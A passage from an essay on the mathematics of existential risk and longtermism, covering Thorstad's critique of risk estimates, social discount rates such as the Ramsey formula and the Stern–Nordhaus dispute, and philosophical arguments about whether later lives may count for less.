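Keeping the risk low would be hard even after the danger had passed. If the target were a risk of one in a million per century, a single reckless century with a risk of one in ten would add about as much risk as 100,000 centuries on target. Ord agrees that many people neglect this problem. He suggests a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to staying within a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget.

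### Thorstad's three mistakes

In his 2023 working paper, Thorstad accuses longtermists of three mistakes: quoting cumulative risk instead of period risk, ignoring background risk, and ignoring how populations change. The journal Ethics published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Ord objects to the word "mistakes" because Thorstad is questioning assumptions about the future, not the mathematics. Ord is right about the word, but these assumptions greatly affect the value of reducing risk.

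**Cumulative risk** is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. With a constant period risk r, it is 1 − (1 − r)^N over N centuries. Bostrom's 10^16 lives require humanity to last ten million centuries. For there to be even a 10^-8 chance of this,

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^−8

r ≈ 18.4 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10^−6

The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^−6, but its formula yields 1.8 × 10^−6. Either way, the risk has to be tens of thousands of times lower than Ord's estimate for this century and stay that low. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction in cumulative risk is a huge reduction in period risk.

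Ord replies that the action only has to help humanity survive until the risk falls for other reasons, and he thinks a one-in-a-million chance of such a fall would be enough. He points out that the nautilus has survived for 500 million years, which shows that very low risks exist.

Ord is right about what the action has to do, but a chance of one in a million is too low to support Bostrom's conservative example. At those odds, the example has 10^10 expected lives, so cutting risk by 10^-8 saves about a hundred people rather than a hundred million. Ord's own guess is much higher, and at 10% the same cut would save ten million lives. The nautilus is also a poor comparison, because it has never had technology that could wipe it out.

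**Background risk** is the risk from everything an action doesn't address. If humanity avoids an engineered pandemic, it could still die out from another cause soon afterwards. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation for spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by a relative 1%. They assumed that, without extinction, ten billion people would be alive at any time for a million years, or 10^16 years of life in total. Using the expert survey, they calculated a cost of $0.125 to $5 per year of life saved.

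With a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad calculates a cost of $50 to $200 per year of life, even if the spending reduces biological risk in every century. If it works only in this century, the cost is $250 to $1,000. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The upper ends of these ranges aren't comparable, because the $5 figure corresponds to a biological risk of 0.05% per century, the lower end of the survey range, while Thorstad uses 0.5% for his $200 and $1,000. Applying his formulas to both ends of the original range gives higher costs.

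| Assumptions | Biological risk of 2% per century | Biological risk of 0.05% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity otherwise lasts a million years | $0.125 | $5 |
| Total risk is 20%, spending works in every century | $50 | $2,000 |
| Total risk is 20%, spending works only this century | $250 | $10,000 |

Most of the increase comes from the shorter future. If the total risk were 1% per century, and half or all of it were biological, even spending that worked only this century would cost $25 to $50 per year of life, which is below the benchmark. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so every figure in the table could justify public spending. But not all of them would make biosecurity a better use of money than health charities.

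Ord sees no mistake here either. He says it is reasonable to assume that humanity might last about as long as a typical species, and that persistent high risk is the more contentious assumption. Another reader asked him why. The question matters because Millett and Snyder-Beattie's result depends on the answer.

**Population change** matters because most estimates of future lives are based on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support. MacAskill, for instance, imagines ten billion people per century for 500 million years. But birth rates are falling, and many demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking around the end of this century. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even without a catastrophe.

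Some people expect groups with high birth rates, or new technology, to reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that decades of labour-saving appliances and fertility treatment haven't stopped the decline. This is a fair case against assuming that the Earth will always be full. But global fertility has dropped from over 5 births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Such a large change is also a reason to doubt that any single rate will hold for thousands of years. Ord thinks the number of people the Earth can support is probably a better guide to population over millions of years than current trends.

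Population assumptions also matter for people who expect humanity to settle the stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, starting a thousand years from now. In this model, reducing extinction risk does more good than health spending if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad adds a thousand-year pause at each new settlement while its population grows, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

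### Whether a modest chance of lasting safety is enough

Thorstad's critics think he gives too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposes only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce the risk to nearly zero and, if it could, only a 10% chance that it would avoid every other catastrophe before then. Multiplying these chances lowers the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10^52 people.

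We can test this reply with Thorstad's formula. Suppose again that the present risk is 20%, an action cuts it by a tenth, and the danger will last either three centuries or forever. The table shows the action's average value depending on how confident we are that the danger will end.

| Chance that the danger ends | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century | Later risk of 1 in 10 million per century |
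|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13v | 12,800v |
| 1% | 1.4v | 1,280v |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1v | 13v |
| 1 in a million | 0.1v | 0.2v |

So the reply succeeds only if the safe period is extremely safe. With a 1% chance that the danger ends, the cost of the biosecurity spending would fall from $250 per year of life to about $18 if later risk were 1 in 10,000, and to about 2 cents if it were 1 in 10 million. Thorstad's calculations for constant risk don't refute someone who gives even a small probability to the last column, because they would have to be nearly certain that such safety is impossible to get an answer close to his.

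Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, gives some reasons for taking the possibility seriously. Nuclear war can happen in any year for as long as the weapons exist, but building superintelligent AI may be a danger that humanity faces only once. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone and no risk afterwards. Humanity then has an 80% chance of lasting ten centuries, compared with 11% if it faces a 20% risk in each of them. Some feared technologies may also turn out to be impossible, in which case they add no risk however much time passes.

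These are good reasons not to treat every risk as permanent. But if each century brings a new invention with its own one-time risk of extinction, the total risk may never fall. Rendall's argument works only if the dangers run out or something protects humanity from all of them. He suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, perhaps a benign superintelligence or settlements in space. When a reader asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5% or 50%, he said it was his subjective judgement, though he felt confident that 0.5% was too low. Critics object to the same kind of estimate when it is given for extinction.

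Bentham's Bulldog also argues that civilisation doesn't need to last very long. If advanced technology made it possible to create huge numbers of happy digital minds, a few centuries could contain more value than millions of ordinary centuries. Thorstad's limit would then no longer hold, even with a constant risk of 20%. If every century after this one were worth a million times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 80,000v. Thorstad's growth models don't include such a sudden jump, although he agrees that digital minds could make a very large population more likely.

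Both replies make the case for reducing risk more speculative than the usual version. A reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post pointed out that the case now requires a technology that could nearly eliminate all other risks, in addition to dangerous technology and a large future. Many people and funders don't believe in such a technology.

The possibility of lasting safety also affects which actions are most valuable. In the three-century example with a later risk of 0.01%, ending the danger one century sooner is worth about 1,280v, ten times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. Halving the later risk is worth about 5,100v. But it is much harder to know how anyone alive today could do either.

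## How discount rates work over long periods

Thorstad's basic model gives a century the same value whenever it comes. Governments treat money differently when they decide whether to build a railway or a flood barrier. They reduce the value of a benefit by a set percentage, the social discount rate, for every year they have to wait for it. If a benefit of B pounds arrives in t years and the rate is r, its present value is

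B ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 3% a year, £100 received in ten years is worth £74 today. £100 received in a hundred years is worth about £5 today, and in five hundred years, less than a hundredth of a penny. Applying a rate designed for railways to Bostrom's calculation would therefore remove almost all the value of the future. Whether the rate should be used this way depends on why it is above zero.

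### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928. Mogensen (2019), in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, gives it as

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the lowest risk-free return that makes it worth giving up consumption now to have more later.

The rate of pure time preference, δ, is how much less weight well-being gets for each year later it comes. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. Eta (η) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice as much to spend, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

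The growth term matters because most economists expect later generations to be richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people in a century will consume about seven times as much as people today. With η at 1, an extra pound will do them about a seventh as much good. If people became poorer instead, g would be negative, and a pound would do more good later than now.

So ηg discounts goods that go to richer people, and only δ discounts well-being itself. A broken leg hurts just as much in a rich country, and being rich doesn't make someone's life less worth saving. A person who sets δ at zero can therefore discount money at 2% a year and still count a life in the year 3000 as much as a life today.

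British officials have applied this distinction to health under *The Green Book*, HM Treasury's manual for assessing public spending. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent study commissioned by the Treasury, examined a version of the manual that discounted most benefits at 3.5% and health at 1.5%. The health rate left out the growth term, which was then 2%.

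Freeman and Groom recommend using one rate for everything and letting the money value of health rise as people get richer. This gives almost the same answer as discounting health at a lower rate. Suppose a treatment will, in thirty years, produce health worth £10,000 at today's values. Discounting £10,000 at 1.5% gives £6,398. Letting it grow by 2% a year to £18,114 and then discounting at 3.5% gives £6,454.

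### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over the formula followed the Stern Review, in which the British economist Nicholas Stern called for rapid cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who models the costs of climate change, objected that the case depended on an unusually low discount rate. Their parameters were:

Stern: 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

Nordhaus: 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%

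A dollar of benefit a hundred years from now is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and less than half a cent at Nordhaus's. The table starts from Stern's parameters and replaces them with Nordhaus's, at first one at a time.

| Change to Stern's parameters | Discount rate | Value today of $1 in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 25 cents |
| δ raised from 0.1% to 1.5% | 2.8% | 6.3 cents |
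| η raised from 1 to 2 | 2.7% | 7.0 cents |
| g raised from 1.3% to 2% | 2.1% | 12.5 cents |
| All three | 5.5% | 0.47 cents |

δ, which gives people less weight because they live later, accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. The growth term accounts for the other 2.7, because Nordhaus expected later generations to be richer than Stern expected, and he gave less weight to extra money for rich people. Only δ applies to well-being, so well-being a century from now gets about 90% of its present weight under Stern's assumptions and about 23% under Nordhaus's. That is a fourfold difference, compared with more than fiftyfold for money.

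Nordhaus also chose δ and η together so that the resulting discount rate would match the returns investors actually earn, so neither number simply reflects his ethics. If a government can earn 5.5% elsewhere, a climate project that returns 2% leaves later generations with less than they could have had. This is a good reason to compare projects with their alternatives, but later generations gain from the other investment only if people keep it going for a century and pass on the proceeds.

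The choice of return also matters. Freeman and Groom report that inflation-linked British government bonds yielded about 2% a year in June 2026. They put the extra return on shares, which compensates investors for risk, at about five percentage points.

### The chance that nobody will be alive

Stern rejected pure time preference as unethical. His 0.1% allows for the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which economists call a hazard rate. A preference for sooner benefits and a chance of extinction both enter the formula as δ and affect the arithmetic in the same way, so people easily confuse them.

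A future benefit helps people only if somebody is alive to receive it. Stern's rate implies a 90.5% chance that humanity survives a century, so a benefit in a hundred years counts for about 90% of the same benefit today. If people are alive then, their well-being counts in full. Someone who discounts for this reason would stop if they learned that humanity was certain to survive, whereas someone who gives well-being less weight simply because it comes later would not.

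Because the hazard rate is a forecast, people can dispute it with evidence. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for this century equals about 0.18% a year, nearly twice Stern's rate, although Ord includes catastrophes that leave survivors. By contrast, Rendall notes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng considers Stern's rate at least ten times too high.

Discounting for extinction counts the same risk twice if the value of the future has already been multiplied by the chance of reaching it, as Thorstad does. A fixed hazard rate is also unsuitable for evaluating measures to prevent extinction, because such measures are meant to lower that rate. Halving Stern's annual hazard rate of 0.1% would raise the chance of surviving a century from 90.5% to 95.1%.

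The Green Book's old rate of 3.5% shows how unclear such allowances can be. It combined 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for "catastrophic risk". If the 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. But Freeman and Groom explain that it also covered individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. They recommend keeping the 1%, but for a different reason, because most public projects pay off best when people are already doing well.

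The risk of a disaster that people would survive lowers the discount rate. A severe economic collapse, for example, would leave people poor, so anything set aside for them beforehand would be especially valuable. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the risk-free rate to allow for this.

Over thousands of years, a constant hazard rate gives results that are hard to believe. At 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which Rendall thinks is much too low. Part of the problem is that nobody knows the true rate. Suppose that Stern's 0.1% and a rate ten times lower are equally likely. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then

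(0.999^10,000 + 0.9999^10,000) ÷ 2 ≈ (0.00005 + 0.368) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.18

Almost all of this 18% comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that uncertainty has the same effect on the overall discount rate. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. To find the expected present value of a future dollar, we have to average its two possible present values, not the two rates.

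| Years ahead | Value of $1 at 1% | Value of $1 at 5% | Average value | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 cents | 61.4 cents | 76.0 cents | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37.0 cents | 0.8 cents | 18.9 cents | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.7 cents | almost nothing | 0.35 cents | 1.1% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the effective rate is the single rate that gives the same present value as the average of the two cases. It starts near 3% and falls towards 1%, because at long horizons the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average. An analyst who used 3% would value a dollar in a hundred years at 5.2 cents, less than a third of the correct 18.9 cents.

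This works only if the rate settles permanently at either 1% or 5%. If it switched between them at random every year, the high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay just below 3% forever.

Freeman and Groom looked for lasting changes of this kind in data on British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and too brief to lower the discount rate much. The rate fell substantially only when they allowed for the possibility that growth would settle at a different level for a long time. In their surveys, many people expected growth to weaken, from 1.5% a year to 1% over the next century. They conclude that the risk-free rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a hundred years, and by little after that.

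A falling rate slows the loss of value but doesn't necessarily stop it. Even at a constant 1%, a dollar in 10,000 years is worth about 10^-43 dollars today. The far future keeps substantial value only if there is some chance that the right rate is zero or extremely close to it. With a 10% chance of a zero rate, a future dollar would be worth at least 10 cents today, however far away it was.

### What economists recommend

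In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts who had published on discounting. They asked the experts about each part of the Ramsey formula separately, and then which risk-free rate each would recommend for public projects with very long-term effects.

The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. For pure time preference, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. Most experts recommended a different rate from the one the formula gives using their own answers, so they evidently considered other things.

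This is more agreement than the argument between Stern and Nordhaus might suggest, but small differences still matter over long periods. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today to an economist who uses a 1% rate and 5 cents to one who uses 3%. For a dollar in five hundred years, the first economist's valuation is about 18,000 times the second's. The 2% rate applies to consumption, while δ applies to well-being. At the median δ of 0.5%, well-being in a hundred years would still count for about 61% as much as well-being today.

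Freeman and Groom, who both worked on the 2018 survey, also reached a risk-free rate of 2% for Britain. They put δ at 0.5%, η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5%. Together with their allowance for disasters, these values give 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a new survey and other countries' rules.

### What governments prescribe

American policy on discount rates has changed twice since 2023. Under guidance from 2003, known as Circular A-4, federal agencies were supposed to use both 3% and 7%. They could add a calculation with a lower positive rate if a regulation had important effects on later generations. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with 2%, falling gradually for effects many decades away. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the 2003 guidance. A dollar in a hundred years is worth about 14 cents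 today at 2%, but about a tenth of a cent at 7%.

Britain has used declining rates since 2003. HM Treasury set the old rates in the table below. Freeman and Groom's recommendations include a lower set of rates for "social insurance" projects, which help most when society is in serious trouble, such as pandemic preparedness. Each rate applies only to the years in its row, so a benefit in year 40 is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the second for 10.

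| Years ahead | Old rate | Recommended, standard projects | Recommended, social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value today of £1 in 100 years | 5.1p | 7.8p | 34p |

Under the social insurance rates, preparing for a pandemic would be more than four times as valuable as a standard project with the same expected benefits in a hundred years. But the reasoning applies to disasters that leave survivors poorer, so it doesn't carry over directly to extinction.

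The Treasury revised the Green Book in October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), the government cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. The Green Book's rates for later years may therefore differ from those in the table.

None of these schedules was designed for the periods longtermists discuss. Since 2018 the Treasury has limited its present-value calculations to 125 years. Freeman and Groom recommend that beyond this point officials stop using standard rates and analyse the effects on people's welfare directly. Their reason is that small errors in the rate compound until they dominate the answer. For projects that affect later generations, they also want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits, so that people can debate separately whether the result is fair.

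## Whether later lives may count for less

Only one term in the Ramsey formula, pure time preference (δ), gives people's well-being less weight simply because they live later. Zero was the most common answer for δ in the 2018 survey of economists, and philosophers agree on zero even more widely. Lloyd (2021) defends a positive rate in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, but lists 25 works that reject one.

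### The case for a rate of zero

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that happiness is worth the same whenever it occurs. He thought we may treat later people differently only because we are less sure how our actions will affect them. Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. But he may not have been so certain. Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he elsewhere gave the world's eventual end almost no present value at compound discount.

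Nordhaus dismissed Stern's rejection of pure time preference as a product of British utilitarianism, but Mogensen points out that John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, rejected it too. The philosopher Simon Caney gives the usual reason: being born later doesn't make a person less deserving or their needs less pressing.

Derek Parfit, first alone and later with the economist Tyler Cowen, argued that people who discount for time usually care about something else that tends to change with time. For example, later benefits are less certain, and later people may be richer. Parfit and Cowen wanted to count these things directly because they don't all change at a steady rate each year.

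In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener tests whether time matters in itself. If the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on without anyone noticing, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow's birthday. But with a discount rate of 1% a year, the pleasure it gives would count for about 21,000 times less.

Over longer periods the results are much harder to accept. At 1% a year, the number of deaths in 10,000 years that one death today would equal is

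1.01^10,000 ≈ e^99.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^43

That is far more people than the 10^24 that Greaves and MacAskill expect if humanity settles space. A person who followed this rule 10,000 years ago would have let all eight billion of us die rather than shorten one neighbour's life by a trillionth of a second. A lower rate only postpones the problem. Riedener calculates that at 0.01% a year, one person's interests today outweigh those of more than 10^43 people living a million years from now.

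### Why a constant rate removes the far future

At a constant rate, the weight of well-being shrinks by the same proportion every year. If the population and its quality of life stay the same forever, the whole future is worth this many years of present well-being:

1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ

At 1% a year, eternity is worth 100 years. The table applies different discounts to the billion years in Bostrom's example.

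| Weight given to later well-being | Present value of a billion years |
|---|---|
| Never falls | 1 billion years |
| Falls by 1% a year forever | 100 years |
| Falls by 0.01% a year forever | 10,000 years |
| Falls by 1% a year at first, then ever more slowly towards zero: 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01 × years) | about 1,600 years |
| Falls by about 1% a year at first, but never below 1 in 500 | about 2 million years |
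| Falls by about 1% a year at first, but never below 1 in a million | about 1,100 years |

The yearly rate falls towards zero in each of the last three rows, but the far future is worth millions of years only in the row where the weight never drops below 1 in 500. The far future's value depends on whether the weight stops falling, and at what level.

### Closer and more distant descendants

Mogensen bases his defence of discounting on family ties. Most people think parents may, and to some extent must, care more about their own children than about strangers. They may also favour their grandchildren, but less strongly, and the ties weaken with each further generation. Mogensen thinks Caney's argument fails because favouring nearer generations doesn't imply that distant descendants matter less in themselves. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, for example, without thinking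 that other people have a lower moral status.

One difficulty is that most future people won't be descended from any given person alive today. Mogensen replies that decisions about problems like climate change belong to everyone alive, and that all future people will descend from the present generation as a whole. He imagines two mothers who can rescue two of three drowning people, but only by working together. The three are the first mother's son, the second mother's daughter, and a stranger to both. Neither mother has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children.

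One of Parfit's two objections to using family ties to support an ordinary discount rate was that he thought such ties made no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five seems much worse if the one is your own child. Mogensen seems right, but you can have a stronger duty not to kill your own child and still have a very strong duty not to kill anybody else's.

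Parfit also objected that the discount rate would have to fall towards zero. Family ties add to the concern we owe everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today. Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test particular rates. At 1.5% a year, a person living now would count as much as 1,710 people in 500 years. We could accept that only if we would also put one of our own ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he considers too much "clan loyalty". He suggests that a future person should never count for less than 1/500 of a person living now.

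Mogensen argues that the test sets a limit even for humanity as a whole, which might seem to have no strangers. If we discovered unrelated human beings on other planets, we would owe them some concern, and it is only an accident that they don't exist.

Even a weight of 1 in 500 can change a decision. The asteroid defence system Greaves and MacAskill describe saves lives at $400 each if the future holds 10^14 people. That weight raises the cost to $200,000, compared with about $3,500 to save a life with malaria nets. But if the future holds 10^24 people, the weighted cost per life is still a tiny fraction of a cent. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think reasons like Mogensen's support only a discount rate too low to challenge longtermism. That is true if the future is vast enough, but not on every estimate longtermists use.

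Mogensen himself concludes that present people may have to make very large sacrifices for later ones. He also thinks much of the discount is optional. A parent may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and donating to poor children, but doesn't have to. Similarly, a generation would often do nothing wrong by giving its distant descendants more weight than the minimum they are owed.

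### Nearness in time

Lloyd makes the bolder claim that nearness in time itself strengthens duties, even between strangers. In his main example, somebody trapped in a bunker can disable only one of two missiles. The smaller would kill the 5,000 people of Town One in five days, and the larger would kill the 6,000 people who will live in Town Two in seventy years. Many people tell Lloyd that this person should save Town One.

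Survey answers give this view some support. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution a hundred years from now was as bad as one next year. But the median respondent also thought a programme would have to save 324 lives a hundred years from now to match one that saves 100 this year, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Lloyd thinks both answers can be right, since two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent one of them. Frederick suggested that some respondents may have doubted that the later lives would be saved.

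These intuitions concern delays of decades, not millennia. Preferring 5,000 lives now to 6,000 in seventy years requires discounting later lives by only about 0.26% a year. Over 10,000 years, that rate would make one life today worth about 200 billion later ones, which few people who favour Town One would accept.

Lloyd explains the intuition by asking what each person can influence. Nobody can change the past or send a signal faster than light, so at any moment we can affect only part of space and time, which he calls our region of moral concern. The prisoner and the residents of Town One can all influence events over the next seventy years, but the people attacked in Town Two will live too late to do so. Lloyd thinks sharing responsibility for the same events is a relationship, like friendship, and can strengthen duties.

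He admits that he can't yet define how much two regions overlap, since space and time may have no end. At least one natural definition would make the discount tiny. Suppose we count only the next billion years and measure the share of our region that someone living here in 10,000 years could also influence. With three dimensions of space and one of time, that share is

(999,990,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^4 ≈ 99.996%

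On this measure, people 10,000 years from now share almost all our responsibilities.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that such a connection creates special duties in any case. If people alive today had owned slaves, they would have shared a duty to pay them reparations, but it would be absurd to treat that merely possible duty as a reason for people today to favour one another. Lloyd's explanation also applies only to people who can have duties, so it gives no reason to save a newborn baby today before one born in a thousand years.

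Lloyd also rejects a constant rate, because he finds it extremely implausible that we should save one person today instead of a billion people at any later date. The weight he gives later lives falls to a minimum above zero, which reflects the duty to save anyone at all. This makes plans inconsistent over time. Suppose we can save either ten people in 1,000 years or fifteen people in 1,100 years. Today both groups have nearly the minimum weight, so we should plan to save the fifteen. In 1,000 years, the ten will be in immediate danger. If a century's delay halves a life's weight, people should then save the ten instead.

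Lloyd thinks we can accept this. A man who knows he will be widowed and remarry may now have most reason to commit his charitable giving permanently to his first wife's cause, even though he will later have most reason to support his second wife's. Mogensen adds that successive generations are different people with different ties, so we shouldn't expect them to have the same priorities.

Lloyd's view also applies to grave harms. Most people who share his intuition think distance in time also weakens the duty not to kill, and some think it weakens that duty more than the duty to save. Someone who agrees will be more willing to accept extra greenhouse gas emissions that relieve hunger today. This is a serious objection to the view, since the people harmed later will suffer no less.

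To test its effect on longtermism, Lloyd takes the lowest cost estimate for biosecurity, about $0.10 per year of life. At that price, $3,500 secures 500 lives of seventy years each, almost all in the distant future. The same money spent on malaria nets saves one life in the near term. The nets are better if a far-future life counts for less than about 1/500 of a present one, which Lloyd finds reasonably plausible. Mogensen suggests the same number as the lowest acceptable weight, so a small disagreement about the minimum can reverse the decision.

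The threshold also depends on how long humanity will last. If the future is a thousand times longer than the biosecurity estimate assumes, the threshold drops to about 1 in 500,000. If the total risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, Thorstad calculates a cost of at least $50 per year of life, or $3,500 for seventy years. Malaria nets would then do at least as well even if later lives were not discounted.

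### Equality and one-way help

Beard and Kaczmarek offer several reasons for discounting, which they think are strongest together. One, based on equality, is that later people will probably be better off, so a benefit to them does less to help people with bad lives. This argument goes further than the growth term in the Ramsey formula, because an egalitarian can give less weight to later people's well-being itself, not just to their money.

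Parfit objected that some later people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their well-being just because they live among luckier people. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those luckier people should be the ones to help. Present-day billionaires could easily make large sacrifices for today's poor, which wealthy Victorians would have struggled to do.

This is a fair point about who should pay for poverty relief, but it doesn't support discounting later lives at a constant rate. If a catastrophe makes later people poorer than us, equality is a reason to favour them, as Beard and Kaczmarek recognise. The point is also a weak excuse for grave harms, because someone who dies at twenty, even in a rich century, may have had a worse life than most people today.

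Another argument for giving priority to people alive now is that people can help those who live after them but not those who lived before. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine injured miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that people can pass through only from A to B. Rescuers in A can help miners in either shaft, but rescuers in B can help only those in B. If all the rescuers cared equally about all the miners, those in B would receive more help in total, so rescuers in A should give priority to the miners in A. Likewise, people alive now can get help only from each other, while later people can get help both from us and from each other.

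The argument works if the later rescuers exist and are willing to act. Beard and Kaczmarek leave open what we should do if we know that later people won't help. Extinction is the clearest case, because it would leave no later rescuers. If only the present generation can prevent a catastrophe, the reason for favouring shaft A disappears. The same is true of a grave harm that later people couldn't repair, such as a poison that remains in the soil for thousands of years.

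Beard and Kaczmarek also discuss the view, defended by the economist Partha Dasgupta, that extending an existing person's life matters more than creating a new person who would be happy for just as long. This supports giving less weight to creating people, but not reducing that weight further if they would live later, since neither a possible child next year nor a possible child in a million years exists now.

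Beard and Kaczmarek nevertheless think that reducing existential risk remains important after discounting.

### Authentic and meaningful lives

Riedener thinks none of family ties, gratitude and friendship justifies a large enough discount on far-future lives to defeat strong longtermism. They can justify caring less about far-future people than about our friends, but we ought to care a lot about strangers too, and the future may contain a quadrillion of them. He therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about unrelated people alive today.

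Riedener's first reason is authenticity. He describes Leah, a Zen teacher who took up the practice through a former partner and eventually admits that meditation bores her and that she doesn't understand the philosophy. Her life seems inauthentic because she builds it around something whose value she can't appreciate. Riedener thinks we would be in a similar position if we devoted our lives to people a million years from now. They might enjoy art made from magnetic fields, or form relationships by merging their minds. Even if we want their lives to go well, we can't know or appreciate what would make them good.

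His second reason concerns meaning. In his example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting daughter with great care. The daughter's happy life gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, even though she wouldn't exist without him. Riedener attributes this to the way the daughter's friendships and values reflect who Djamila is. Any good our actions do a million years from now will reflect us even less than the daughter's life reflects Egan, because countless other causes will have shaped it.

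These reasons depend on how strange later lives are and how indirectly we affect them, so they don't provide a yearly discount rate. They also depend on what makes a life good. Riedener assumes that a good life includes things like friendship and achievement, and he accepts that if only pleasure mattered, we could care authentically about pleasure in the far future. The same seems true of pain. Someone who wants to prevent torture in a million years knows why it is bad, so the argument from authenticity barely applies to grave harms. The argument from meaning still applies, but the victims might reasonably object if we left them to suffer because saving them would add little meaning to our lives.

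Riedener thinks that at some point we may put people alive now first, however many future people are at stake. Dividing the value of later lives by some number wouldn't allow this, because a larger future could always make up for the reduction. A person who considered people alive today only when choosing between options that were equally good for the future would be alienated from almost everything they could understand or directly affect.

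This is a good objection to strong longtermism as a rule for an individual's whole life, but it is less convincing for governments. Riedener's example is the United States choosing between aid to Ukraine and AI safety, but a government has no life of its own to make authentic or meaningful. He agrees that we should probably do much more for the far future, so his argument limits how much of our lives longtermism can take up but leaves the case for acting on it.

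### How much each generation must save

The economist Kenneth Arrow worried that complete impartiality would demand too much of people alive today. If a sacrifice now would benefit every later generation forever, the endless series of benefits would outweigh it, however small each benefit was. Impartiality would therefore require us to make that sacrifice, and then usually another.

The Ramsey formula shows how large the sacrifice might be. If investments always earn a return of r and δ is zero, consumption should grow at r ÷ η. To grow that fast from savings alone, a society has to save a share s of its income, where

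s × r = r ÷ η

s = 1 ÷ η

With η at 1.5, people should save two thirds of their income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

But pure time preference isn't an especially effective way to reduce the required saving. If investments earn 4% a year, raising δ from zero to 1% lowers it only from 67% to 50%. Keeping δ at zero and raising η to 3 lowers it to 33%, because extra consumption is then worth much less to richer generations. New technology would also make later people richer without such heavy saving.

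Parfit replied that if we think no generation has to make such extreme sacrifices, we should say so directly. A discount rate would excuse us from trivial sacrifices as well as extreme ones. At 1% a year, it wouldn't be worth spending a penny today to save a billion lives in 10,000 years. We can believe that the suffering of poor people abroad matters as much as our own without thinking we must give them most of our income, and we can take the same view of people in the future.

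Beard and Kaczmarek think Arrow was objecting to unfairness as well as to the size of the sacrifice. They describe a miner who passes trapped colleagues as she climbs out of a collapsed shaft. She could rescue them more easily than people on the surface could, but it seems wrong to leave all the work to her. They suggest that a project for later people should earn more than the long-term interest rate before we require the present generation to pay for it.

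That rule does give a yearly rate, but the rate compounds. At 2% interest, a benefit in 1,000 years would have to be about 400 million times its cost today. This might be a reasonable limit on compulsory saving for richer descendants, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to leave them a lethal poison.

### Futures that never end

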